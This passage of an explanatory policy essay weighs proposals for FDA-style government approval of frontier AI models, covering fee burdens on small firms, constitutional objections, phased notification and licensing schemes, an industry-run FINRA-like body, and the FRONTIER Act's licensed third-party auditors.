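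Approval can also entrench large companies. The FDA's standard fee for a PMA, $579,272, would be 29% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $2 million a year, and 0.03% for one that takes in $2 billion. Producing the required evidence costs even more than the fee. *Certified Safe* proposes subsidies for newcomers, and the FDA charges small firms less. Approval may even help newcomers, because cautious buyers have more reason to trust an unknown firm that has passed an independent test.

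The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, fears that officials would use approval to punish companies they dislike, especially because AI produces speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a general approval system would be constitutional, partly because Congress could leave flexible rules to an expert agency. A court might well accept limits on an agent's payments more readily than limits on what a model writes.

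The government issued its June order against Anthropic without an approval law, which weakens the concern that such a law would give it new powers. According to another Cato Institute article, an established process like the FDA's at least requires technical reasons tied to specific risks, while the White House's improvised approach does not.

Supporters have proposed gentler ways to begin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs, then requiring a structured argument that each run is safe, and perhaps later requiring permission. Sexton wants mandatory review before release and at least $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, which now has $15 million. In October 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for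 FDA-style approval, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026).

The main alternative is a body closer to the industry. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that companies and the administration might agree on something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the broker-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House.

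The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would have the government license private firms to check developers' safety claims. A firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Sexton warns that these firms could become rubber stamps, because the developers they check would pay them. Steamboat inspection had the same weakness until the act of 1852. An AI law could borrow that act's remedy by having the government collect a fee from developers, assign a checker to each, and stop a developer that fails one check from trying another firm.
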